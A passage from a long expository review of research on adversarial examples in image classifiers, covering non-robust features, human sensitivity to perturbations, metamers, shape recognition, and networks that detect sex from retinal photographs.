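5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong. If the perturbations contained nothing of general use, the new network would learn nothing about real cats and dogs. But it did much better than guessing, both on CIFAR-10 and on a selection of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection:

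| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, although its scores are lower. A fixed rule might label every dog "cat" and every cat "deer", so a network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something else that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

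The fixed rule also answers an objection to the random version, that a perturbation may add a faint trace of the new category's visible features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging perturbations from several networks can bring out a recognisable shape, such as a frog. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Under the fixed rule, the original visible content is much stronger than any trace of the new category and would lead a classifier to the wrong answer.

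Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised a problem with the definition, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. A feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, such as a good measure of furriness plus an irrelevant faint pattern. An adversary could reverse the combined feature by changing only the useless part. But a network trained on images changed this way would learn nothing that helped with ordinary photographs, so the experiment is evidence against this explanation.

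The experiment may also explain why perturbations that mislead one network can mislead others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other types of network on the relabelled images. The first network's perturbations most often misled the types that had learned the most from these images, as one would expect if different networks learn similar non-robust features.

### The same test on medical images

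Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label test on five medical datasets, including X-rays, ultrasound images, CT scans and microscope slides. They limited the perturbations to 4 grey levels out of 255. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did better than guessing on all five datasets. Their accuracy, averaged across categories, was 81.62% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%. Because of this averaging, a network could not score well just by choosing the most common category.

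A robust network, which relied mainly on robust features, scored 83.68% on the same pneumonia X-rays, so the two kinds of features were almost equally useful for that task.

To find out how much accuracy depends on non-robust features, Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with robust ones. Discouraging non-robust features cost between 2 and 12 percentage points. They then altered the test images by, for example, blurring them, changing the contrast or adding noise. On four of the five datasets the ranking reversed, and the ordinary networks did worse by 8 to 33 points. The exception was pneumonia. The largest changes were in two datasets:

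| Test images | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, altered | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, altered | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Blurring, for example, averages neighbouring pixels, which would cancel most of a pattern like the one in the template example but leave the outline of an organ intact. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its classifier might therefore lose far more accuracy than it gained from using non-robust features.

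The comparison probably overstates the harm from these features. Adversarial training exposes a network to altered images, and that exposure alone might make it more tolerant of noise and blur. Mouton and colleagues did not train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap. All the alterations were artificial, so the effect of a real change of scanner is unknown. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so they had lost much of the detail that a doctor would use, and no doctors took the test. The experiment is good evidence that the images contain useful non-robust features, but not that specialists could never see them.

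Non-robust features can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### Real patterns and faults in the network

Adversarial examples that work by changing useful features reveal information in images that people miss. Other adversarial examples exploit faults in one particular network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these *adversarial bugs* and developed a way to distinguish them from examples that change useful features.

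They trained four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' outputs for each image and measured how far the perturbation moved that average. They then divided this distance by the typical difference in the average between ordinary images of the two categories. A score of 1 means that perturbing a dog image moves the average as far as replacing it with an image of a real cat would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fools only the attacked network, so it probably exploits a fault in that network.

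Both kinds of perturbation were common, but the mix depended on the strength of the attack. When pixels could change by at most 1 grey level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8. The smallest perturbations, which are the hardest for people to see, are therefore the most likely to be bugs.

Crawford and colleagues then repeated the relabelling test and got accuracies of 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule, fairly close to the original results. When they designed the perturbations to mislead one network but not the others, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Randomly flipping, cropping, slightly rotating or recolouring images with these perturbations returned the network to the correct answer 85.7% of the time. Ordinary perturbations still produced the wrong answer 95.1%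 of the time after the same changes.

*Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, provides further evidence that these are separate weaknesses. With perturbations limited to 1 grey level, it reduced the share of successful ones scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest change needed to manipulate features that the networks shared stayed at about 3 grey levels on average, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13.

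A high score still does not prove that a feature belongs to what the image shows. All five networks had the same design and learned from the same images, so they could share a flaw in the design or rely on a quirk of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether features remained useful across four ways of training a network, some without labels. Robust features remained useful, but non-robust features taken from networks trained with labels became largely useless to networks trained in the other ways. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

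That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The faint pattern in the template example is real and almost perfectly predictive, but a network that learns without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of pictures, might gain little from representing it. The result is better evidence that non-robust features are useful for only a narrow range of tasks than that they do not exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another explanation, that perturbations exploit interference between features that a network stores in overlapping form.

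### Alien features and artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that it is a mistake to ask only whether these features are signal or noise. The relabelling test is good evidence that many of them are not noise, but a feature can predict something reliably and still be an artefact. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light sources in a photograph are, but its shape and colour depend on the lens and nothing like it was in the scene. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably triggered a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in Buckner's vision was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

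A feature that people cannot see may still be real and worth studying. Many birds have a fourth type of cone and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might not understand how the birds choose mates. Some of the features that networks use may likewise be "alien", meaning real but available only to a different kind of perception.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that people evolved a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense has proved useful for prediction. But it evolved for only some kinds of problem. Networks that start from a different measure of similarity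 might make better predictions about, say, how proteins fold, using features no one finds natural.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell alien features from artefacts. The first is to classify non-robust features and find out which design choices produce each type. The second is to look for the same feature with many different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. The third is to intervene and see what changes. Medicine that stopped an observer's migraine would not change the forest they were looking at, whereas if scientists could control how a protein folds by manipulating a feature, that would be strong evidence that the feature is real.

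By these standards, the evidence on non-robust features is mixed. They appear in several types of network, which suggests they are not an artefact of one design, but they mostly do not carry over to other kinds of training. Few experiments intervene on the objects pictured. Researchers could photograph the same objects with several cameras to test whether the features depend on the object or the camera. The relabelling test cannot distinguish between these possibilities because its training and test images come from the same source.

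Buckner points out that whether something is an artefact also depends on what people want to know. The trace that a scanner leaves in an image is an artefact to a doctor, but an investigator can use it to work out which scanner produced the image.

### The range of images that a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain adversarial examples without reference to particular features. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a category as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. If this set is large enough, almost any image is close to some member of it, so a small change is enough to mislead the network.

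To measure such a set, they started with images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident that each showed, for example, a cat. They then calculated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 possible directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along suitably chosen perpendicular directions, the *participation ratio* is

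d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10² / 10 = 10. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, d is close to 1.

For a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary images correctly, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For ordinary photographs of one category, it was about 10. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues treat the photographs as an estimate of what people perceive as a cat or a truck. They conclude that machine and human perception are exponentially misaligned, because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

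A simplified model shows how the dimension of a set of images could affect its distance from a given image. If each of an image's 3,072 pixel values is a random number between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two values averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random images averages 3,072/6, or 512. Now suppose the second image can be any member of a set that extends far enough in d directions. Choosing the closest member removes the difference in those directions and leaves an average squared distance of (3,072 − d)/6. Salvatore and colleagues calculated a version in which the set is an ellipsoid of limited width. There, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072.

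They also compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions and needed larger changes to noise before they classified it confidently. Even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. For a few of their categories with the lowest values, between 80 and 140, the adjusted noise began to look like a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

The human figure of 10 is weak because it comes from photographs in the dataset, not from asking people which images they would confidently call a cat. People would surely accept many images outside the dataset, including drawings, photographs in false colours and photographs with visible noise. Even faint noise varies in all 3,072 directions without making a cat unrecognisable, so the full set of images people would call a cat must also extend in every direction. The participation ratio gives little weight to such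 small variations, so they would not raise it to anywhere near 3,060, but 10 is probably too low.

The network's figure has a different problem because it depends on where the search begins. If a network is easy to mislead, a search that starts from noise can stop almost immediately, leaving nearly the same noise, with variation in almost every direction. Broderick and colleagues found a similar effect in their synthetic images, which kept the grain of the noise they started from. Salvatore and colleagues also ran searches that began with ordinary photographs and found that these needed slightly smaller changes. The resulting images would presumably have a participation ratio much closer to that of photographs. The gap between 3,060 and 10 is therefore partly due to the difference between noise and photographs.

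Their test of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, fits this reading. The participation ratio was more than 135,000 out of 150,528 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of meaningless letters. Since the ratio was similar without a meaningful concept, it probably measures how easily a search can find an image that the model matches to the text. The correlation across the 18 networks may have the same cause, since the search has to move further from the noise when a network is less sensitive to small changes.

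Standard networks assign noise to familiar categories with high confidence, and people almost certainly would not. But the networks may still be responding to something real. The template detector, for example, accepts every picture whose total exceeds 5,000. That set extends in all 10,000 directions, and almost all the pictures in it look like noise to a person, yet the detector is almost never wrong about whether the pattern is there.

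## Whether people respond to the patterns that mislead machines

Researchers have often assumed that people cannot see adversarial perturbations. Testing this requires measuring both whether people notice that an image has been altered and whether the alteration makes them more likely to choose the classifier's wrong answer. Either can happen without the other. The grain in an old photograph of a cat, for example, is easy to see but does not make the cat look like a dog. If a perturbation that changes a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" also makes people more likely to say "dog", their visual systems must detect at least some of the pattern, even if they are not aware of it.

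### Noticing the alteration

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed photographs of birds to 330 people and asked whether each picture had been altered. Everyone saw ten photographs, each in its original form and in four versions in which an attack had changed the pixels by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255. People almost always missed the 1-level changes, but they noticed 4-level changes more than half the time and 8-level changes more than 80% of the time. Yet a 1-level attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on such photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%.

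These conditions made detection fairly easy, because the participants knew what to look for, had seen examples, and could compare versions of the same bird. People who come across an altered photograph without warning would presumably notice less.

The size of a change is also a poor predictor of whether people notice it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that process both images and text. People flagged 42% of the altered images when pixels could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. In a second test, ten people saw images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16, and picked the half that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from two others. Changes of the same maximum size can look like obvious blotches or blend into the photograph's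 texture.

Both detection studies asked people to judge single images, so the results depend on how readily people call an image altered (their criterion) as well as on their sensitivity (d′). People who flag 42% of altered images have a d′ of about 1.1 if they also flag 10% of untouched ones, but a d′ of zero if they flag 42% of untouched ones.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine". Their first experiment used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects, such as a round, golden blob it labelled "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with the network's label and a label from another pattern. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

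Seven more experiments varied the images and the choices. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated how often people actually agreed with the network:

| Images | Choices | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
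| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | All 48 labels (two experiments) | about 10% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

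The two ways of counting differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses will match the network on one image out of 48, on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. By that method, about 45% of people who guessed would count as agreeing with the network. Of the 335 real participants, 89% did, but none matched it on even half the images.

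Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depended on the alternative labels they were given. One pattern contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". A person choosing between "volcano" and three random labels might pick "volcano" because lava is orange. When the researchers instead used alternatives that shared features with the patterns, such as "lighter" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement across ten patterns fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels and was more than 99% confident in its answers.

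In another experiment, the researchers replaced the patterns with others that the network classified just as confidently under the same labels. People's agreement with the network varied greatly, and it fell below chance for the patterns that people thought looked least like the label. People also did no better than guessing on a new set of static-like images, either overall or on any single image.

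These experiments are a weak test of whether people are blind to the patterns that mislead networks, because most of the patterns were plainly visible. The altered digits differed from the originals in up to 14% of their pixels. People saw the orange curve but did not take it as evidence of a volcano. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher the faint perturbations spread across a whole photograph, some of which are too small to change any pixel on a monitor.

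*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a forced-choice test with an added "Cannot tell" button, intended to separate recognition from lucky guesses. The button helps to show what people think they recognise, but it also makes the results depend again on how sure each person must be before naming something.

### A glimpse of an altered photograph

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether perturbations could change how people classify ordinary photographs. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. In each session, they chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure caused mistakes even with unaltered photographs, which made it easier to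 measure a small additional effect from the perturbations.

The researchers designed the perturbations to mislead ten networks at once, since a perturbation that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another. They added a layer to each network that blurred the image away from the centre, as the eye does. Pixels could change by up to 32 grey levels, enough for people to notice, so the experiment tested whether the perturbations swayed people rather than whether people could detect them.

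As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of light and dark the same but broke the match between the perturbation and the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones usually misled them. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations, but far from everyone did. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright version than with the flipped one.

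*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants in each category, so it probably uses the same data. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

The flipped control does not rule out that upright perturbations hide important parts of the animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to choose between cat and dog, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations, compared with 8.9% with flipped ones. Either the upright perturbations hid part of the animal or people remained slightly susceptible to them.

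Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of an aeroplane to make networks classify it as a dog, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour either answer. With changes of up to 40 grey levels, people chose the intended answer significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

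This is good evidence that people associate something in the perturbations with the intended category. It does not show that people respond to perturbations too faint to notice, or that they do so when they have time to look properly.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then limited the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels and let people look for as long as they liked. People will call a clear photograph of an omelette an omelette even when it has a faint pattern added. The researchers therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, so that only the perturbations could guide the choice.

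They ran three main versions of the experiment, each with nearly 400 people:

- Both images showed the category in question. The researchers had altered one to increase networks' confidence in that category and the other to reduce it. People chose the first image 53% to 55% of the time, averaged over all four sizes. This task was the most natural, but a perturbation might have made a cat more catlike simply by sharpening the photograph.
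- Neither image showed the category in question. One had a perturbation towards it, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This matched the overall strength of the two perturbations, and people chose the intended image 55% to 57% of the time. But one image might still have looked more distorted than the other.
- One image had a perturbation towards one category, such as cat, and the other towards another, such as truck. People answered a question about each category in separate blocks of trials. They again chose the intended image 55% to 57% of the time.

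The third version is the most convincing. If people simply preferred the sharper or less distorted image, they would choose it whichever category the question named. They could score above 50% overall only if their choices depended on the question.

Even 2-level changes had an effect, but it was tiny. In the third version, people chose the intended image 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. These scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network. As in the inattentional blindness experiments, the human score could reflect a clear perception on a few trials or a weak impression on every trial.

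The result shows that people have some sensitivity to these perturbations, at least when two versions appear side by side. It does not establish whether they were aware of any difference, since they were only asked which image looked more like the category. An odd-one-out test on the same images would help determine whether people saw a faint difference or were influenced without being aware of one.

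Edges may explain part of the effect. In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations from a network that could directly relate distant parts of an image over those from a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods. The preferred perturbations tended to follow edges in the photograph. People also tended to choose a perturbation more often when its edges were stronger, though the correlation across image pairs was only 0.16.

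### Robust networks find changes that sway people

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to design the perturbations and produced much larger effects. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

When the researchers altered images to disrupt a robust network's answer, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same overall size made using an ordinary network did not steer people toward the target category. Blending in a real photograph of that category, within the same size limit, did not either.

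The disruption was about the same at any exposure between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people gave the intended answer 55% of the time. However, perturbations had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a comparable robust network.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, but they measure size differently. They square the change in every colour value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, add up the squares and take the square root. The largest perturbations in the results above measured 30. The images had 150,528 values, so if the change were spread evenly, each value would change by

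30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 grey levels out of 255. This is more than the largest changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' unhurried experiments, and ten times the total size that the robust network had learned to resist. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, so the images remained much closer to their originals than to other photographs. But many of the changes were probably visible, and some may have amounted to drawing parts of a new animal over the old one.

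The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people respond to hidden patterns, but much better evidence about which patterns they respond to. Training discourages a robust network from using non-robust features, so a perturbation must usually change more robust ones to alter its answer. Those changes also altered people's answers, while an ordinary network's perturbations of the same size did not. Veerabadran and colleagues found much smaller effects, which are compatible with this result because their paired images removed the influence of the original object.

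*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends this approach from people's answers to activity in high-level visual areas of the brain. Smaller changes may also sometimes have a strong effect. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two images altered by up to 8 grey levels to mislead an unusually robust classifier. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. But this informal demonstration used two selected images, a short list of answers and no control group, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes would sway people.

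### Images that look the same to a network

Adversarial perturbations expose differences that affect networks more than people. Model metamers instead test for differences that are obvious to people but don't affect a network.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for many networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used the method for making synthetic textures, but matched a network's activity at a chosen stage instead of a set of image statistics. They checked that the network assigned the new image to the same category as the original photograph, then asked people what the new image showed.

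If a network discarded only information that people do not need for recognition, people should recognise its metamers. People could often recognise metamers from the early stages of the networks, but those from late stages often looked like meaningless noise or patterns to them, even though the networks still classified them correctly. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

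Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which tended to fail on the same images as people did. Many of the differences that one network ignores therefore affect other networks as well as people. Ignoring them is a peculiarity of that network rather than a trait that networks share, just as some adversarial bugs mislead only the network under attack.

The search started from noise, so the results cannot show how often such failures would occur among ordinary images.

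### Making robust classifiers disagree

Perturbations made using robust networks sway people, and people recognise these networks' metamers more easily, which might suggest that the networks divide images into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by searching for images on which robust classifiers disagree.

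Ordinary photographs are a poor way to compare classifiers. A photograph of a lion shows its shape, fur and surroundings, so two classifiers can both answer correctly for different reasons. Images on which classifiers confidently disagree, called *controversial stimuli*, are a severe test of how well each classifier predicts human choices. If one chooses "lion" and the other "race car", at least one must differ from whatever a person answers.

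Earlier researchers had made controversial images by adjusting pixels directly. People often saw nothing recognisable in the results when both classifiers were robust. Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator trained on photographs and adjusted its inputs. They generated 22 candidates at a time, measured each classifier's confidence in its assigned answer, and shifted the search towards the most successful candidates. The resulting images were often odd but contained forms that looked like objects.

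The experiment used 1,008 images, three for each combination of a pair of classifiers and the two different answers they gave. Four robust classifiers made six possible pairs, and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship, made 56 ordered pairs of answers. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classifiers' answers with no time limit and saying how confident they were.

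People largely agreed about what the images showed. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the nine other people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. It matched the four classifiers' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people had classified the same way. When people said they were certain, their choices matched other people's answers about 93% of the time, but matched the classifiers' answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

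The two classifiers that produced an image always gave opposite answers, so whenever a person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other. The average score of the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however similar they were to people. Individual scores could still differ, and a classifier that matched human judgement would have agreed with people on almost all of its images. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real experiment, the scores were near 50% and no classifier clearly stood out.

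The test also finds weaknesses specific to the classifiers it targets, so Reznik and colleagues showed the same images to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. These predicted people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, which is well above chance but below the 85.9% achieved by using other people's majority answers.

A majority can be easier to match than any individual, so the researchers also compared single classifiers with single people. Two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time on average. A person and one of the 17 classifiers agreed 67.3% of the time, about as often as two of the classifiers agreed with each other (67.2%). The classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

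Robust training limits how a classifier responds to small changes in its training photographs, but does little to determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should lie among unfamiliar images. This helps to reconcile these results with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Robust networks can share enough features with people to find image changes that affect people's judgements, yet still categorise many unfamiliar images differently.

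The test favours people in one respect. The researchers could search for images on which a particular classifier gives unusual answers, but they could not run the same search on a particular person, so individual people may misjudge some images in unusual ways that nobody has yet found.

### Silhouettes

People recognise a cat from its shadow, but many networks struggle to. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports on a study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, published in *iScience* in September 2026. They compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, without an outline, or repeated many small objects across the picture so that the overall shape disappeared.

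No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. Networks trained on both images and text were more like people overall, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most networks failed because they responded mainly to the crosses. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) gives examples in which networks classified cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

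An earlier paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, had found a similar weakness in a handful of networks. One of the better ones ranked the right answer first for 12 of 40 black silhouettes and in its top five for another eight. Colour could also mislead it. It correctly classified a black silhouette of a cannon, but its top five answers for the same shape in red included "fire engine".

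A network receives every pixel of a silhouette, so its input includes the outline, but its training has given the outline too little weight. The people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment instead relied too heavily on shape.

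## What networks read in medical images that specialists do not

Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray. Specialists who read these images had not thought either was possible. Several groups have trained networks to do each task, so the images clearly contain the information. It is less clear how much of this information people could see, and how much of it comes from the patient's body rather than from how the hospital took the image.

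### Sex from photographs of the retina

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs, mainly to estimate risk factors for heart disease. The network also distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would correctly tell which was which 97% of the time. Some later papers report this as 97% accuracy, but judging photographs one at a time is harder. If the network's scores for men and women form two equally wide bell curves, its d′ is about 2.7 and it would classify at most 91% of single photographs correctly.

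Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. The hospital used a different camera model, but most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. The network correctly classified 85.4% of the 144 photographs without such disease, but only 69.4% of the other 108. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for telling the sexes apart. However, the network was trained mostly on healthy eyes, which may be the real reason it did worse on diseased ones.

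The same network identified the person's sex correctly in 77.0% of 714 photographs that were too poor for specialists to assess. Korot and colleagues suggest that the network used slight variations in brightness that people probably cannot see. But they did not test people on those photographs, and a picture too blurred to show a tiny bulge in a blood vessel may still show the course of the large vessels.

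In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify sex from retinal images of patients with diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar so that the networks could not use differences in these to identify sex. A network first trained to classify ordinary photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to identify sex from healthy retinas reached 0.75.

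The number of training photographs accounts for much of the difference between these results:

| Network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues, 2018 | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues, 2021 | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 (healthy eyes) | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 (diabetic eyes) | 2,071 | 0.75 |
| *Learning from small data*, 2023 | 1,746 | 0.72 |

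Delavari's group suggests that diabetes may add differences between the sexes, because its 2025 network did slightly better than the 2023 one with fewer photographs. But the margins of error overlap almost completely, and the group did not test the 2025 networks on photographs from another source.

### The evidence that specialists perform at chance

The 2025 paper says that ophthalmologists cannot detect sex above chance, citing a forced-choice test that Delavari and colleagues ran in 2023. That test excluded diseased eyes, so it cannot show how well specialists would do with diabetic ones. The ophthalmologists also did better than chance after a short lesson. The test therefore supports the narrower claim that ophthalmologists without special training do not recognise sex in healthy retinas. Korot and colleagues also write that retina specialists cannot readily do the task, but they did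 not test any.

The trained ophthalmologists' 65.9% amounts to an AUC of 0.66. The 2023 network on which their training was based scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. The ophthalmologists therefore did about as well as that network, but far worse than Poplin's.

### Differences that researchers have measured

In 2020 Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues tried to identify people's sex using only measurements that ophthalmologists already knew how to make. They photographed the retinas of about 110 adults in their twenties and recorded about 40 measurements for each eye. These included the angles of the main arteries and veins, the shape of the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the amounts of red, green and blue at several places around it. A regression program combined the measurements into a weighted sum, with a penalty on large weights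 to limit how closely it fitted chance patterns in the small sample. To test the method, the researchers predicted each person's sex using weights fitted to everyone else's data.

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) notes that women's optic discs were more oval than men's, one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea, and their retinas were greener and bluer. The AUC for judging sex was 0.78.

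Delavari and colleagues object that the 2020 study compared about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if none of the 40 really differed, an average of two would appear to differ at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is a good reason to doubt individual items on the list, but a weaker objection to the AUC, because the weights used to predict each person's sex were set without that person's data. The small sample is a bigger problem for the AUC, leaving it uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction.

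Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to Yamashita's paper under the same title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, agreeing about the vessels but not the colours. They trained their own network to identify sex, with 82.9% accuracy, and covered areas of each photograph with grey squares to see which parts affected its score. The area around the optic disc did so in about 80% of photographs. When they examined that area, they found that the angles between vessels differed between the sexes. Yamashita's group had reached the same feature by starting from an earlier finding that women's eyes are shaped more like rugby balls.

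Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour between the sexes, but this is weak evidence that none exists. To bring out the vessels, they had subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which also removes broad differences in colour. They acknowledge this, and add that networks trained on the original photographs gave rather different answers from those trained on the processed ones, which suggests that colour carries information about sex.

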